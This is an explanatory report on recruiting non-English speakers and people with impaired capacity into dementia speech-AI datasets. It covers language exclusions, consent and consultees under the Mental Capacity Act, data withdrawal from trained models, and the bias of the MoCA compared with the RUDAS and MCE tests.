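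Language is not a protected characteristic in British equality law, but it is closely tied to nationality and ethnic origin. Sherman and colleagues therefore warn that excluding people by language may amount to indirect discrimination if the exclusion is out of proportion to the aim of the research.

A team that keeps the language requirement should state which skills it covers and how staff will check them. Isaacs and colleagues found trials that required "fluent" English or the ability to communicate, often without specifying whether that meant speaking, listening or reading. Recruiters then have to guess, and some people judge a person's English by appearance before hearing them speak. CAMERA has a clearer rule: candidates must rate themselves at least 3 out of 5 on each of speaking, understanding and reading, and a staff member confirms the rating.

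### How many people an English-only rule removes

CAMERA is recruiting 300 people aged 55 to 85 in Toronto, 100 each from South Asian, Chinese and White communities. Marawi and colleagues justify testing in English partly with census data showing that about 71% of South Asian and 56% of Chinese Canadians aged 65 and over can converse in it. The same figures mean that English-only testing excludes about 29% of older South Asian Canadians and 44% of older Chinese Canadians, whatever their health.

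The true losses are probably larger, because someone who can chat with a neighbour in English may not manage questionnaires written for readers aged about 11 to 14. CAMERA also requires eight years of schooling, and its first 200 participants averaged 16.5. Chan and colleagues point out that people with less education are at greater risk of dementia, so rules about language and literacy disproportionately exclude the people dementia research most needs.

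CAMERA has staff who can help in Punjabi, Hindi, Urdu, Cantonese and Mandarin, which may put participants at ease, but its tests are in English. The Asian Cohort for Alzheimer's Disease, with about 5,000 participants of Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese ancestry in the United States and Canada, uses translated tests. The Asian cohort collects lifestyle information mainly by questionnaire, while CAMERA gives each participant brain scans, eye-tracking tests and a walking assessment. A team with a fixed budget may have to choose between more measurements per person and more languages.

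### How dementia can erode a second language

Census figures describe everyone over 65, but a dementia dataset needs people with the disease, which may have damaged their English. *Normal and abnormal aging in bilinguals*, a review, describes older people who go back to using one language after a lifetime of using two. People often use their second language mainly at work, so after retirement they may hear mostly the language of home. Older bilingual people can also find it harder to stop one language from interfering with the other, and dementia can make these problems worse.

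Evidence on how dementia affects bilingual people's two languages is limited. *Uncovering the Mechanisms Responsible for Why Language Learning May Promote Healthy Cognitive*, a later review, reports that both languages decline in Alzheimer's disease. In a study of people with dementia who spoke Frisian and then Dutch, words learned earlier in life were better preserved. In a report on two other patients, both went back to their first language before early symptoms of dementia appeared. According to the review, such studies are often small and inconsistent in design, so they can't show how many patients lose their second language first, or how quickly.

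Even a modest loss of English would matter for recruitment. If dementia took away usable English from a third of the older Chinese Canadians who once had it, the share of patients who could meet an English requirement would fall from 56% to about 37%. Those who still met it would tend to have the mildest illness, which would also distort any estimate of the tool's sensitivity.

A failed language check can therefore mean two things. A healthy woman who can't follow the English prompts probably never learned enough English. But if the woman from Somalia ran a shop in English for twenty years and now answers only in Somali, her failure may be a symptom, and the rule excludes the kind of person the researchers are looking for. Recruiters can often tell which is true by asking a relative how well she spoke English at 50.

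Asking for someone's first language is not enough either. *More Delusions May Be Observed in Low-Proficient Multilingual Alzheimer’s Disease Patients* describes an 80-year-old former nurse with MCI who mostly spoke Taiwanese, used Japanese with her husband and their friends, and could read and write only in Japanese. She rarely used Mandarin. A picture description in Taiwanese might suit her, but a reading task would have to be in Japanese. Patients like her were never equally good at all their languages, so the imbalance that researchers see after dementia begins was partly there before.

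### Three explanations for the missing Sheffield patients

Pahar and colleagues recorded no impaired multilingual participants, possibly because the study required English and excluded people with diagnosed conditions, and because the centres lacked patients. The study also excluded people with severe active mental illness, or with an illness such as cancer or heart failure that might prevent long-term follow-up.

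The explanation that the centres had no patients doesn't fit easily with the explanation that the impaired candidates lacked the English for the test, which implies that some impaired people came forward. Both could be true if "patients" means people with a diagnosis and the impaired candidates had none. But Pahar and colleagues don't say how many impaired people they met, or how they established that someone who could not do the English assessment was impaired.

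The rule excluding people with a diagnosis would be the easiest obstacle to remove. That would take a change to the protocol, approval from the ethics committee and a consent procedure for people who may lack capacity. The rule may have seemed natural if the team regarded the centres as a source of healthy volunteers. *Artificial intelligence as a tool for cognitive impairment screening* (Wurtz, Manchester and colleagues, 2025) describes a New York tool that uses medical records and recorded speech. The tool's dataset also included only English speakers with no diagnosis of MCI or dementia. The rule makes more sense there because the tool is meant to find impairment that doctors have missed, but it still works only if the researchers test everyone they enrol to learn who is impaired.

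A version of the assessment in Somali or another community language would be the most expensive remedy. If the centres really had no patients who needed it, it would go unused there, so the team would have to recruit elsewhere first.

Fixing only one obstacle could therefore still leave the dataset with no impaired Somali speakers. A sensible first step would be to ask the local memory clinics how many Somali, Chinese and South Asian patients they saw last year and how many needed an interpreter. This would take weeks instead of years, and would show whether to spend money on adding a language or on recruiters.

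### Alternatives, and where they fail

Bilingual staff are the simplest addition. *PD GENEration*, a genetic study of Parkinson's disease, provides all its participant documents in English and Spanish and has set up sites with Spanish-speaking coordinators and clinicians. The Washington Heights-Inwood Columbia Aging Project in New York has accepted people fluent in either Spanish or English since 1992, as *Longitudinal decline in semantic versus letter fluency* describes. This works well where one second language dominates, but a study in Sheffield would need several people to cover its communities. A Somali-speaking champion can explain an English test, but participants will find it no easier to answer.

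Interpreters can cover more languages, but hospitals sometimes struggle to find them. Recruiters have also worried that interpreters may not explain the idea of a trial correctly. In a speech study, if an interpreter relays the answers, the recorded words and pauses are partly the interpreter's, so interpreters are best used before recording starts, to explain the study and put the participant at ease.

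Translated tests let people demonstrate their abilities in a familiar language, but a literal translation may change the difficulty. For instance, naming words that begin with P is a different task in Mandarin. Adapting a test properly requires writing new versions, piloting them and collecting healthy people's scores for comparison, and the adapted test may still have some bias.

Recording in the first language is the most complete solution but also the most demanding. The team needs prompts, transcribers, speech recognition that works for older speakers, and clinicians who can make a reliable reference diagnosis in that language. Pahar and colleagues list several existing collections that include Chinese, Greek and Spanish, but these offer limited help because researchers generally gathered each language in a different country. A Mandarin speaker in China may talk quite differently from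 one who has spent forty years in Sheffield and mixes in English words. Researchers could usefully record each bilingual participant in both languages on separate days to see whether a person who looks impaired in English also looks impaired in Somali, although the second session would take more time and the participant might do better in it through practice.

The best account of how these methods work in practice comes from eRADAR, an American trial that searches health records for older people at high risk of undiagnosed dementia and invites them to a brain health visit. One site recruited Cantonese, Mandarin and Spanish speakers alongside English speakers. Karliner, Elop and colleagues (2025), in *Recruitment and engagement of non‐English speaking participants in dementia research*, reviewed the staff's notes on 574 participants and found comments about language for 83. The team still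 had difficulties, despite using translation and consulting bilingual patients.

Some health records listed the wrong language, which hampered recruitment. A team can avoid this by asking about language on first contact, ideally through someone who can switch languages. Deafness and memory problems made conversations across a language barrier even harder. Staff often had to go through a relative or other carer to reach the participant, and sometimes they never reached them. At the visit, the carer and the participant were not always equally fluent in the same language, and staff had to decide which version of the MoCA to give bilingual participants. A team planning a Somali or Cantonese arm should write down in advance who makes that decision and on what grounds, because two recruiters may otherwise test similar people in different languages.

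Funding for language work also has to cover the studies that people are invited to join. *A cognitive screening program in community‐based medical clinics to facilitate Latino participation* describes an American programme that offered older Latino adults a place on a research registry. About 7% of those who accepted went on to join at least one of 45 dementia studies, compared with 17.3% in an earlier programme for non-Latino White patients. Most of the 45 studies excluded people who did not speak fluent English. Distance, transport and worries about procedures such as lumbar punctures probably kept others from joining.

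### Logging who was excluded, why and in which language

Seven of the 15 studies from which Sherman and colleagues wanted screening figures had never collected them. CONSORT 2025, the current reporting guideline for randomised trials, recommends publishing how many people researchers assessed and why they excluded some, where the figures are available. A community centre that recruits fifty people can record everyone who comes in more easily than a busy emergency department can.

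AI-READI has part of the system already, since Matthies and colleagues ask people who decline to say why and record the answer. That covers refusals, but someone who can't read the invitation will not reply to it. A fuller log would have a line for everyone whom a champion approached, or whom a family mentioned, and who did not complete the test. These entries are invented:

| Age | Strongest language now | English at 50 | Why the person did not complete the test | What might have helped |
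|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70s | Somali | Used it daily at work | Could no longer follow the English prompts | A Somali version |
| 60s | Somali and English | Fluent | Had a dementia diagnosis | A change to the eligibility rules |
| 80s | Cantonese | None | Could not hear the laptop | Headphones and a Cantonese version |
| 70s | Punjabi | Some | Declined after a phone call in English | A call from a Punjabi speaker |

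Staff should record language, hearing, speech and memory separately, ticking all that apply. They should also note who made the judgement and whether the person tried the test or the recruiter assumed she couldn't do it. Because the people in the log have not agreed to take part, it should contain no names and give age only in bands, and the team should clear it with its ethics committee.

The champion and a researcher could read the log together monthly. Twenty entries like the first would justify paying for a Somali version, while twenty like the second would mean the team needs a new protocol and a conversation with the memory clinic. When the team releases the dataset, it can publish the totals by language and reason so that outside developers know who is missing from the recordings.

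## Obtaining consent from people with limited English or impaired capacity

When a recruitment log records that someone "could not consent", she may have been able to make the decision but not in English, or she may have dementia that prevents her from making it in any language. A Somali speaker who has capacity needs an interpreter and a translated form so that she can decide for herself. A man who forgets the beginning of an explanation before he hears the end needs the legal safeguards for people who lack capacity.

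*PROCESS-2*, the shared set of CognoMemory recordings, excluded both people with limited English and people with impaired capacity. Pahar and colleagues required enough English "for consent or assessment procedures". This ties the language of consent to the language of the test, but a team can easily use a different language for each. For example, a Somali speaker may know enough English to name animals for a minute but still want data sharing explained in Somali.

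### Telling a language barrier from a lack of capacity

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs research with adults who cannot decide for themselves. The Health Research Authority (HRA), which oversees research ethics review in England, describes a two-stage test in its guidance *Mental Capacity Act*. The assessor first establishes whether the person has an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, then whether it leaves them unable to understand, retain or weigh the information for the specific decision, or to communicate a choice by any means.

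Poor English is not an impairment of the mind, so a healthy adult who understands nothing on an English information sheet still has capacity. The law also presumes that every adult has capacity until someone establishes otherwise, and researchers must give people all practicable help to decide. The most obvious help is to explain the study in the person's own language.

Researchers are more likely to mistake limited English for impaired capacity when the person already has a diagnosis. Suppose a researcher explains recording, storage and sharing in English to a Cantonese speaker with MCI, and asks her to repeat it. She translates in her head, loses the end of the sentence and answers, "You want my voice." Because she has MCI, the researcher blames her memory, though she might have explained the study well in Cantonese. Her short answers and pauses could lead CognoMemory to the same error.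 The people most likely to be misjudged in this way are also those the dataset most lacks.

The team may then exclude her, or ask her son about a decision that was hers to make. Conversely, if her son interprets, he may, out of kindness, make a confused reply sound clear, and the researcher will accept a signature from someone who hasn't understood.

Assessors can reduce both errors by working in the person's strongest language, with an interpreter who relays unfinished and muddled sentences without correcting them. They should check that any hearing aids work, choose the time of day when the person thinks most clearly, and try again on another day if the result is doubtful, since capacity can fluctuate. The HRA makes the researcher responsible for judging capacity, with advice from care professionals where appropriate.

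Few studies describe how they judge capacity to consent. In *How often do Australian government-funded interventional trials exclude adults with intellectual disability?*, Kargodorian, Christidis and colleagues (2026) reviewed the registry entries of 685 trials. They found 119 (17%) that excluded people who could not consent, and only one that specified an assessment. Eighty-four trials required English. The researchers left out trials restricted to people aged 55 and over, so the percentages cannot be applied to dementia research, but the findings suggest that recruiters often judge capacity without a stated method.

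### Explaining the study in the participant's language

American hospitals have detailed rules for obtaining consent from people with limited English, which a British team could borrow. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Obtaining and Documenting Informed Consent of Subjects Who Do Not Speak English* (2021) requires both a written document in the participant's language and an interpreter. University Hospitals' *Consenting Non-English Speakers Tip Sheet* (2023) adds that staff should ask whether the person can read, and match the translator to the person's dialect. Punjabi speakers from India and Pakistan generally use different scripts, and some older people read neither. A recording they can replay at home would reach more of them than a leaflet.

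People with fairly good English may also need a consent process in their first language. The University of Utah IRB's *Consent Process for Non-English Speaking Participant* (2024) recommends this for anyone who speaks some English but is comfortable having official conversations only in their first language. Many of the 202 participants from the Sheffield and Bradford centres may fit that description. Pahar and colleagues report that everyone gave informed consent, but do not state the language used.

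Relatives are convenient interpreters because they are already there and the participant trusts them. But a daughter interpreting for her mother may replace the word "dementia" with something gentler, or leave out the risks because she wants her mother to take part. The mother may also be unwilling to discuss her memory in front of her daughter. A professional interpreter avoids most of these problems, but may know little about AI and should go through the explanation with the researcher beforehand. The daughter can still be in the room to reassure her mother, as long as someone else interprets.

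Nodding is poor evidence of understanding, particularly from someone who is being polite to a guest. In a British study, *Engaging With a Community of Practice in Dementia*, a researcher checked capacity on a video call by asking people with dementia to explain in their own words what the study was about, that it was anonymous and voluntary, and that they could withdraw without giving a reason. For a voice dataset, the researcher could ask:

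- What will we record?
- What will the computer learn from it?
- Who else might hear your voice?
- What can you do if you change your mind?

A wrong answer to a question that checks understanding is a reason to explain the study again more simply. Repeated wrong answers begin to suggest a lack of capacity only if the person has had the explanation in their own language, with suitable help.

### The American short form

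US regulations allow researchers to use a short consent form in the participant's own language that lists the kinds of information they must give, while someone explains the actual study aloud with a witness present. UC Irvine's *Informed Consent Process* requires the witness to be an adult from outside the study team and normally not a relative, though the interpreter can serve as the witness. The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) also allows this.

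The short form usually contains nothing about the study itself, so participants go home without a written account of what they agreed to. *Non-English Speaking Persons*, the US National Institutes of Health's guidance for its researchers, therefore allows the form only for people the team could not have expected to meet, and only if it is clearly in their interest to join before a translation is ready. Under the guidance, researchers should not use the form if they have time to translate the full document, and they can use it no more than three times per language.

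The short form would be hard to justify for a team recruiting at a Somali community centre, because the team expects Somali speakers and can delay recording them without endangering anyone's health. Translating the full document costs money, but the team can then use it for every Somali speaker it meets.

### When the person cannot decide in any language

Sections 30 to 34 of the Mental Capacity Act govern research with adults who lack capacity. Section 30 covers "intrusive" research, meaning any research that would legally need consent from a person with capacity. This includes interviews and questionnaires as well as medical procedures, so it also includes a speech recording linked to a diagnosis. Such research is unlawful unless an approved ethics committee has authorised it, and university ethics committees do not qualify. CognoMemory already has approval from an NHS committee. To include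 people who lack capacity, the Sheffield team would have to submit an amendment with a revised protocol and new information sheets.

Section 31 sets conditions for approval. A dementia speech dataset could probably meet them, but a committee would have reasonable questions.

| Condition | The team's case | A possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| The research is connected with a condition that impairs the participant's mind or brain, or with its treatment | Dementia is such a condition | None |
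| Research confined to people with capacity could not be as effective | Results from mild dementia do not show how well the tool detects moderate dementia | Most people who need a screening test may still have capacity |
| The research may benefit the participant without a disproportionate burden, or aims at knowledge of the condition's causes, treatment or care | Earlier detection could improve care | The Act does not mention detection, so the team must show the link to care |
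| Where the participant is unlikely to benefit, the risk is negligible and the research neither intrudes significantly on freedom or privacy nor is unduly invasive | Answering questions carries little risk | Sharing a recognisable voice may be a significant intrusion |

The objection about capacity is the hardest to answer. If the tool is for people with early symptoms, its developers can learn a lot from patients who can still consent. Their best reply is the evidence that some minority ethnic groups are diagnosed later, with more severe symptoms, so these patients may have lost capacity by their first visit to a memory clinic. A team should support that argument with figures from its local clinics, because the committee must have reasonable grounds to believe it.

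Under section 32, the researcher must then look for a consultee, someone who cares for the person or takes an interest in her welfare, but not as a paid or professional carer. The Act does not require the consultee to live nearby, so a son in Lahore who phones every evening might qualify. If the researcher finds nobody suitable, she must nominate someone unconnected with the project, which rules out a champion who works for the study.

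The researcher tells the consultee about the project and asks for advice on whether the person should take part and what she would probably have wanted. The consultee does not consent on her behalf. If the consultee advises that she would have refused, the researcher must leave her out, or withdraw her if she has already joined. If the advice is favourable, the researcher still has to decide whether to include her.

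Section 33 protects the participant during the study. Researchers may not do anything she appears to object to, by resisting or otherwise, unless it protects her from harm or relieves pain or discomfort. They must respect any earlier statements of her wishes that they know about, and put her interests above those of science and society. If she indicates in any way that she wants to leave the study, they must withdraw her without delay.

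Section 34 covers people who lose capacity during a study, but only if the study began before these rules took effect in October 2007. In newer studies, consent generally lapses when capacity does. The team must then either withdraw the person or, with the committee's approval, consult someone about keeping them in the study. Under *Better Conversations with Primary Progressive Aphasia and other rare dementias (BCPPA plus)*, the protocol for a British trial, the relative or friend who joined the trial with the person is invited to become the consultee, and staff watch the person for non-verbal signs of reluctance.

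These rules do not apply to drug trials, in which a legal representative gives consent, or to Scotland and Northern Ireland, which have their own laws. The United States also uses a representative who consents on the person's behalf. According to its health department, HHS, state or local law determines who can be one, so a team recruiting in several states may need a different procedure in each. An American representative's agreement legally counts as consent, whereas in England the researcher remains responsible for the decision even when a consultee agrees.

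The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* is the main international statement of ethics for medical research. *Chasing 'vulnerability' across six decades of the Declaration* describes how the 2024 revision stopped treating vulnerability as a fixed trait of certain individuals and began treating it as a situation people may be in. The revision recognises that exclusion can perpetuate or worsen health disparities, and requires researchers to weigh the harms of exclusion against those of inclusion. For a speech dataset, the harms of inclusion are distress and loss of privacy. The main harm of exclusion is that clinics may use the resulting tool on people for whom nobody has measured its errors.

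### How often people who lack capacity are left out

Even in conditions that commonly impair capacity, most trials exclude people who lack it. Shepherd, Wood and colleagues (2019), in *Protection by exclusion?*, searched a registry for British trials completed between 2015 and 2018 in conditions such as dementia, stroke and learning disability. Of the 81 trials, 15 allowed adults who lacked capacity to take part, including six of the 25 dementia trials. The figures predate the current push for inclusive research, but they show that researchers rarely used a law that had been available for a decade.

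Finding a consultee is one difficulty. Across the trials with data, 634 of 1,631 participants who lacked capacity (39%) needed a professional to act for them. The proportion was 57% in the largest care home trial, but in a community dementia trial all 23 participants who lacked capacity had a relative or friend to act for them. Some relatives of care home residents felt unable to advise, and others never replied. Teams that recruit through families should therefore find consultees more easily, although 23 people is a small sample.

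Ethics committees can make it harder to include people who have no close family. *Maximising inclusivity in care home research* describes a trial, AFRI-c, whose team proposed care home staff as nominated consultees. The ethics committee at first rejected nominated consultees altogether, so residents without close family could not take part. One home could not join at all because most of its residents had no close family. The committee later approved nominated consultees from outside the homes, but this helped less than the team had hoped. Before applying for ethics approval, a dementia team should therefore agree with local GPs or an independent charity on who will act for people without family.

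NIHR's *INCLUDE Impaired Capacity to Consent Framework* helps researchers plan trials that include people with impaired capacity to consent. Its four questions include whether the design will make it harder for these people to join or remain in the trial, and it is most useful before researchers apply for funding. Eleven teams commented on a pilot version, and some realised that they had, without much thought, been excluding people who could not consent. The pilot collected opinions, so it can't show whether the framework increases recruitment. The NIHR has a separate framework for ethnicity. A team that wants to recruit Punjabi speakers with dementia should work through both, because its translation plan may leave out consultees, or it may plan to involve consultees but assume that they read English.

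### A Punjabi speaker, his daughter and a voice recording

Suppose the Sheffield team has built a Punjabi version of its test and obtained approval to include people who lack capacity. Mr Gill, an invented participant, is 79, has moderate dementia and lives in Bradford with his daughter, who looks after him unpaid. A Punjabi-speaking researcher phones the daughter, who says he reads Gurmukhi slowly, hears better on his right side and is clearest before lunch.

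The researcher visits one morning with a second Punjabi speaker from outside the family, who will observe the capacity check. The researcher uses pictures to explain that she would like to record Mr Gill's voice, that a computer will learn from it, that other researchers may listen to it and that he can stop whenever he likes. He is happy to talk, but believes she has come about his heart tablets. She explains again in shorter pieces. By the time she tells him that other researchers may listen, he has forgotten the part about the recording. The same thing happens on a second morning.

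She concludes that he lacks capacity for this decision and writes down why. Forgetting the visit the next day would not have been enough to show this, because he needs to retain the information only long enough to decide. He might have understood a simpler study well enough to consent, such as one in which the team recorded him once and deleted the file that evening.

The researcher then asks the man's daughter whether she is willing to be his consultee. The daughter receives, in the language she prefers, as much information as her father would have received if he could decide. The researcher explains that the question is what he would have wanted, which may differ from what his daughter wants. The daughter thinks he would have enjoyed helping the doctors but would have hated strangers hearing him search for words. The protocol allows people to take part without sharing their recordings,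 so the researcher enrols him and marks his recording for use only by the Sheffield team. If the protocol had required sharing, the researcher would have had to leave him out.

Mr Gill answers the memory questions and enjoys describing a picture. During the animal-naming task he turns away from the laptop and mutters in Punjabi that he is sick of this. The researcher stops the test. Someone who did not speak Punjabi might have kept recording and treated the muttering as part of his answer. If he objects only to naming animals, he can try the reading task another day. If he indicates that he wants to leave the study, the researcher must withdraw him, even if his daughter wants him to continue.

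Eight months later, his daughter says that he has become suspicious of recordings and would not want the team to keep his. The team deletes the audio and transcript, but it has already trained a classifier on them.

### What makes consent to an AI dataset different

The team can't remove Mr Gill by deleting part of the classifier, because training adjusts the whole model to fit everyone's recordings together. The reliable way to take him out is to retrain it without his recordings, which should be cheap for a small classifier on the team's own computers. Retraining becomes expensive once the model is part of a commercial product, and the Sheffield team can't guarantee his removal once outside researchers have trained their own models on the recordings. The Mental Capacity Act requires the researcher to withdraw the person, but its research sections don't mention models already trained on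 that person's data.

An honest information sheet would explain that if a participant withdraws, the team can delete their recordings and leave them out of later models, but may be unable to remove the recordings' influence from models already trained. It could also give a waiting period, such as 30 days, before a recording enters any training set. If the team keeps a list of everyone who has downloaded the data, it can tell them to delete a withdrawn participant's file, though it can't check that they all do.

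Voices are also hard to anonymise. Before releasing *PROCESS-2*, Pahar and colleagues replaced names with codes, and removed names, locations and sensitive personal references from recordings and transcripts. They released audio from only the two word-naming tasks and one picture description, which reveal less than the questions about school and memory. But a friend could still recognise a speaker's voice. The risk is greater in a small community, where "male, 79, dementia" and a Punjabi accent may describe only a handful of people.

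They also kept the speech of people who helped during the test. If Mr Gill's daughter prompts him, her voice will be in the dataset, so she should give her own consent as a participant as well as her advice as his consultee. Without her consent, the team should cut her voice.

When people sign a consent form, the research team often doesn't know how the dataset will later be used. A recording collected to detect dementia might help train software that guesses a caller's age or ethnic origin. Nobody can give informed consent to every future use, but the team can ask people to decide separately on each use it already knows about.

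| Question for the participant | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| May we record you and use the recording to test our tool? | The person does not take part |
| May we use it to train our tool? | The team uses it only to measure errors |
| May approved researchers elsewhere use it? | The recording stays with the team |
| May a company use it in a product? | The team keeps it out of commercial models |
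| If you later lose the ability to decide, may we keep it? | The team deletes or anonymises it when that happens |

People with MCI particularly need to consider whether researchers may keep their data if they lose capacity, because about half of them go on to develop dementia, according to Pahar and colleagues. The HRA allows researchers to keep identifiable data after a participant loses capacity if the participant specifically consented to this and the research needs the data. Asking at the start takes a minute, but a team that forgets may have to find hundreds of consultees.

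Adding questions makes the consent form more precise but harder to understand, and a person with mild cognitive impairment who could make one decision may not manage five. The team can make this easier by asking the questions one at a time and treating any that the person does not understand as a "no". Someone who understands and agrees to only recording and testing would still help to measure sensitivity, which the dataset needs more than another training example.

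### When the person asking is a trusted neighbour

Research champions can make consent better informed. They know which words for dementia cause offence, and they may recognise a polite "yes" that means "no". Trust matters because Black and South Asian participants in Marchant and colleagues' study named stigma and racism in medicine among the reasons people stay away from research. A researcher and a community partner screened the study's volunteers and ran the discussions together, and everyone who completed the screening agreed to take part.

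That result might show how well trust works, or only that people who were not interested never reached the screening. It could also mean that people found it awkward to refuse. A woman loses nothing by refusing a stranger from the university, but if she refuses the champion, she may worry about seeing her at the centre every week. The champion also learns who has memory problems, which some families hide even from relatives.

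Champions can also keep people out. A well-meaning champion may never mention the study to a neighbour she thinks is too frail or too private to be bothered. This leaves another person with impaired capacity out of the dataset without anyone asking him or his family.

Ideally, the champion introduces the study and someone else takes consent. The person should then have a few days to decide, and be able to refuse by texting or phoning the researcher, who need not tell the champion. The champion should not also be interpreter, witness and consultee, since the participant would then have nobody independent to turn to. The champion should sign a confidentiality agreement and offer the study to every eligible family, unless the family has asked her not to.

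### Who may see the data afterwards

The Sheffield team does not make its full dataset public, for privacy and ethical reasons. It has shared a subset from participants who gave appropriate consent, including *PROCESS-2*, which outside researchers can obtain through controlled access on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models. This is a sensible compromise for voice recordings, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison between multilingual and monolingual speakers on the full data.

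AI-READI, the American diabetes dataset, also controls access and forbids researchers to redistribute the data. Its public release withholds sex, race and ethnicity, which protects participants but stops outsiders from testing models for bias.

The missing fields can affect ordinary analysis too. When Purkayastha, Perumbilly and colleagues (*A Multimodal Type 2 Diabetes Registry on DHIS2*, 2026) loaded the data into DHIS2, a health information system that many countries use, they could classify several heart measurements as normal or abnormal. They could not classify the corrected QT interval, a measure of the heart's electrical recovery, because its normal range differs between men and women.

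Withholding ethnicity labels protects people less in a speech dataset than in a dataset of glucose readings, because a listener can often guess a speaker's background from the accent. It hinders bias testing equally in both. Including the labels still adds some risk, since someone could use them to sort hundreds of recordings by ethnic group and diagnosis in seconds.

A team can let outside developers check how their models perform for each group without publishing participants' ethnicity and first language. It could keep these labels on its own computers, accept the developers' models, and send back the false positive rate and sensitivity for each group. It should withhold results for very small groups, since an error rate for three people could reveal how the model classified each of them. The team would need to explain this use when asking for consent, which it can do simply: "We will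 use your language and ethnic group to check whether the computer is fair to people like you."

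## Choosing tests and diagnoses that hold across languages

After recording a Somali speaker, a team still has to decide whether she has dementia, MCI or neither. If this reference diagnosis comes from a test that is unfair to her, the model learns the same bias, and checking the model against the diagnosis does not reveal it.

### How a paper test shapes what the model learns

Volunteers at a community centre usually have no clinic records, so a paper test may be the only evidence of their cognition. Suppose the test wrongly labels 48 of 100 healthy Somali speakers as impaired. A speech model that reproduced those labels exactly would appear to make no errors, although its true false positive rate would be 48%. Adding more recordings labelled with the same test would not help.

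The Sheffield team avoided this problem in its main experiment by treating everyone from the community centres as healthy. It recurs in a second experiment, where a model predicted each person's score on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), an older 30-point test. Pahar and colleagues calculated those scores from results on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), and 183 of the 406 people with scores came from the four centres. If a healthy woman loses four points because of her English, a model that predicts the lower score is counted as accurate. The same problem could arise if the team used its later method, which calibrates diagnoses against cognitive scores, with these groups.

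A better reference diagnosis comes from a clinician who has not seen the score under study. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Goudsmit, van Campen and colleagues (2018) studied 144 patients, mostly of Turkish or Moroccan origin, at three Dutch outpatient clinics. Nearly half could not read or write. Specialists diagnosed each patient without seeing the two scores being compared. They interviewed the patient and a relative through a professional interpreter, examined the patient, and looked at laboratory results and other cognitive tests.

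Even these diagnoses were uncertain. The specialists rated their confidence at 7.4 out of 10 on average, and 23% of the patients they diagnosed with dementia had only "questionable" impairment on a separate severity scale. Goudsmit and colleagues also asked relatives to rate how the patient had changed over ten years, using a questionnaire whose results do not depend on schooling or language, but only those who could read Dutch could complete it. A British team could avoid this problem by reading the questions aloud in Somali or Punjabi.

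### What the MoCA, RUDAS and MCE ask

Many memory clinics use the MoCA. Researchers in Australia designed the Rowland Universal Dementia Assessment Scale (RUDAS) for people from varied backgrounds, and a European group later extended it into the Multicultural Cognitive Examination (MCE).

| Test | Main tasks | Normal score | Items most open to bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCA, 10 minutes | Draw a cube and a clock, name animals in pictures, remember words, repeat sentences, subtract sevens, list words beginning with one letter, give the date | At least 26 out of 30 | Repeating sentences, listing words by letter, subtraction |
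| RUDAS, 10 minutes | Remember a four-item shopping list, identify parts of the body, alternate hand movements, draw a cube, explain how to cross a road safely, list animals | At least 23 out of 30 | Listing animals, drawing the cube |
| MCE, 15 to 20 minutes | The whole RUDAS, then remember ten pictures, list things sold in a supermarket, read 12 clock faces without numbers | At least 70 out of 100 | As for RUDAS |

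Asking people to list words that start with a given letter can measure pronunciation as much as memory. Somali and Arabic have no P sound, and speakers often use B instead. *Assessing the Utility of Automated and Pen‐And‐Paper Cognitive Assessment Tools* (Illingworth, Pahar and colleagues, 2026) quotes a participant who answered the P task with "Book, bravo, bank, bye, balloon, pants". Under the usual rules, only the last word counts. The P task is one of CognoMemory's 14 prompts, so the problem affects the speech recordings as well as the paper tests. Translators of another test, the Addenbrooke's Cognitive Examination (ACE-III), replaced P with a "sh" sound in an Egyptian Arabic version.

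Supermarket items seem to be easier than animals to name in a second language. Illingworth and colleagues found that people with better English named more animals (a correlation of 0.45), but the link was much weaker for supermarket items (0.14). They suggest that this is because people use shopping words every day but rarely need the English names of animals such as hyenas. The supermarket task is still not neutral. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of the Swedish Version of the Multicultural Cognitive Examination* (Torkpoor, Frolich and colleagues, 2024), it was the only part of the MCE on which foreign-born patients did significantly worse than Swedish-born patients, although most of the foreign-born patients had an interpreter.

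RUDAS scores also depend somewhat on schooling. In *Prevalence of Neurocognitive Disorders in the Elderly Quechua Population Using the Q-RUDAS*, more than half of about 500 older people in the Peruvian Andes understood the instructions for the drawing task but struggled to do it. In an Ethiopian study, *Validation of the Rowlands Universal Dementia Assessment Scale (RUDAS)*, people with more schooling scored higher.

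### False alarms among 200 healthy adults

Illingworth and colleagues gave all three tests to participants from the four Yorkshire community centres. Research champions recruited 205 people whose English they judged good enough, tested them in English and gave each a £25 gift card. The 200 who finished every test had a mean age of 50 and an average of almost 14 years of education.

| Test | Score counted as normal | Healthy people labelled impaired |
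|---|---|---|
| MoCA, standard cut-off | At least 26 | 47.5% |
| MoCA, lower cut-off | At least 23 | 19.5% |
| RUDAS | At least 23 | 3.4% |
| MCE | At least 70 | 2% |

The standard MoCA wrongly flagged 95 people and the MCE four. MoCA scores were on average 0.68 points higher for each step up a five-point scale of English proficiency, from "basic" to "first language". The difference between the ends of the scale is nearly three points, enough to lower a score of 27 to about 24. For RUDAS, the increase per step was about a third as large and not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with a small effect of English on RUDAS scores or with none.

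The lower MoCA cut-off removed more than half of the false alarms and the significant link between English proficiency and passing, but people with less schooling were still more likely to fail. Bias in the MoCA also extends beyond second-language speakers. Illingworth and colleagues cite an American study in which it misclassified healthy Black participants at twice the rate of White ones.

Illingworth and colleagues do not describe how they established that the participants were cognitively healthy. Undetected illness can't plausibly explain 95 failures in a group with a mean age of 50, but it could explain one or two of the four people the MCE flagged.

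The greater limitation is that nobody in the study was known to be impaired, so a test that called everyone healthy would have produced no false positives and beaten all three. RUDAS and the MCE may have done well because they are fair, or because they are easy enough for people with early dementia to pass. Illingworth and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell which, and finding out would require studies that include patients.

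### Whether RUDAS and the MCE miss dementia

Studies with patients usually report sensitivity alongside specificity, the share of unimpaired people whom a test correctly clears (100% minus the false positive rate). In *Validation of a brief Multicultural Cognitive Examination (MCE) for evaluation of dementia* (2019), Nielsen, Segers and colleagues tested 66 people with dementia and 123 without at six European memory clinics. About half of the 189 came from ethnic minorities. At the cut-off of 70, sensitivity was 92% and specificity 93%, according to *Multicultural Cognitive Examination (MCE)*, a guide from Denmark's national dementia centre, Nationalt Videnscenter for Demens. The MCE therefore missed about five of the 66 patients and wrongly flagged about nine of the 123 others.

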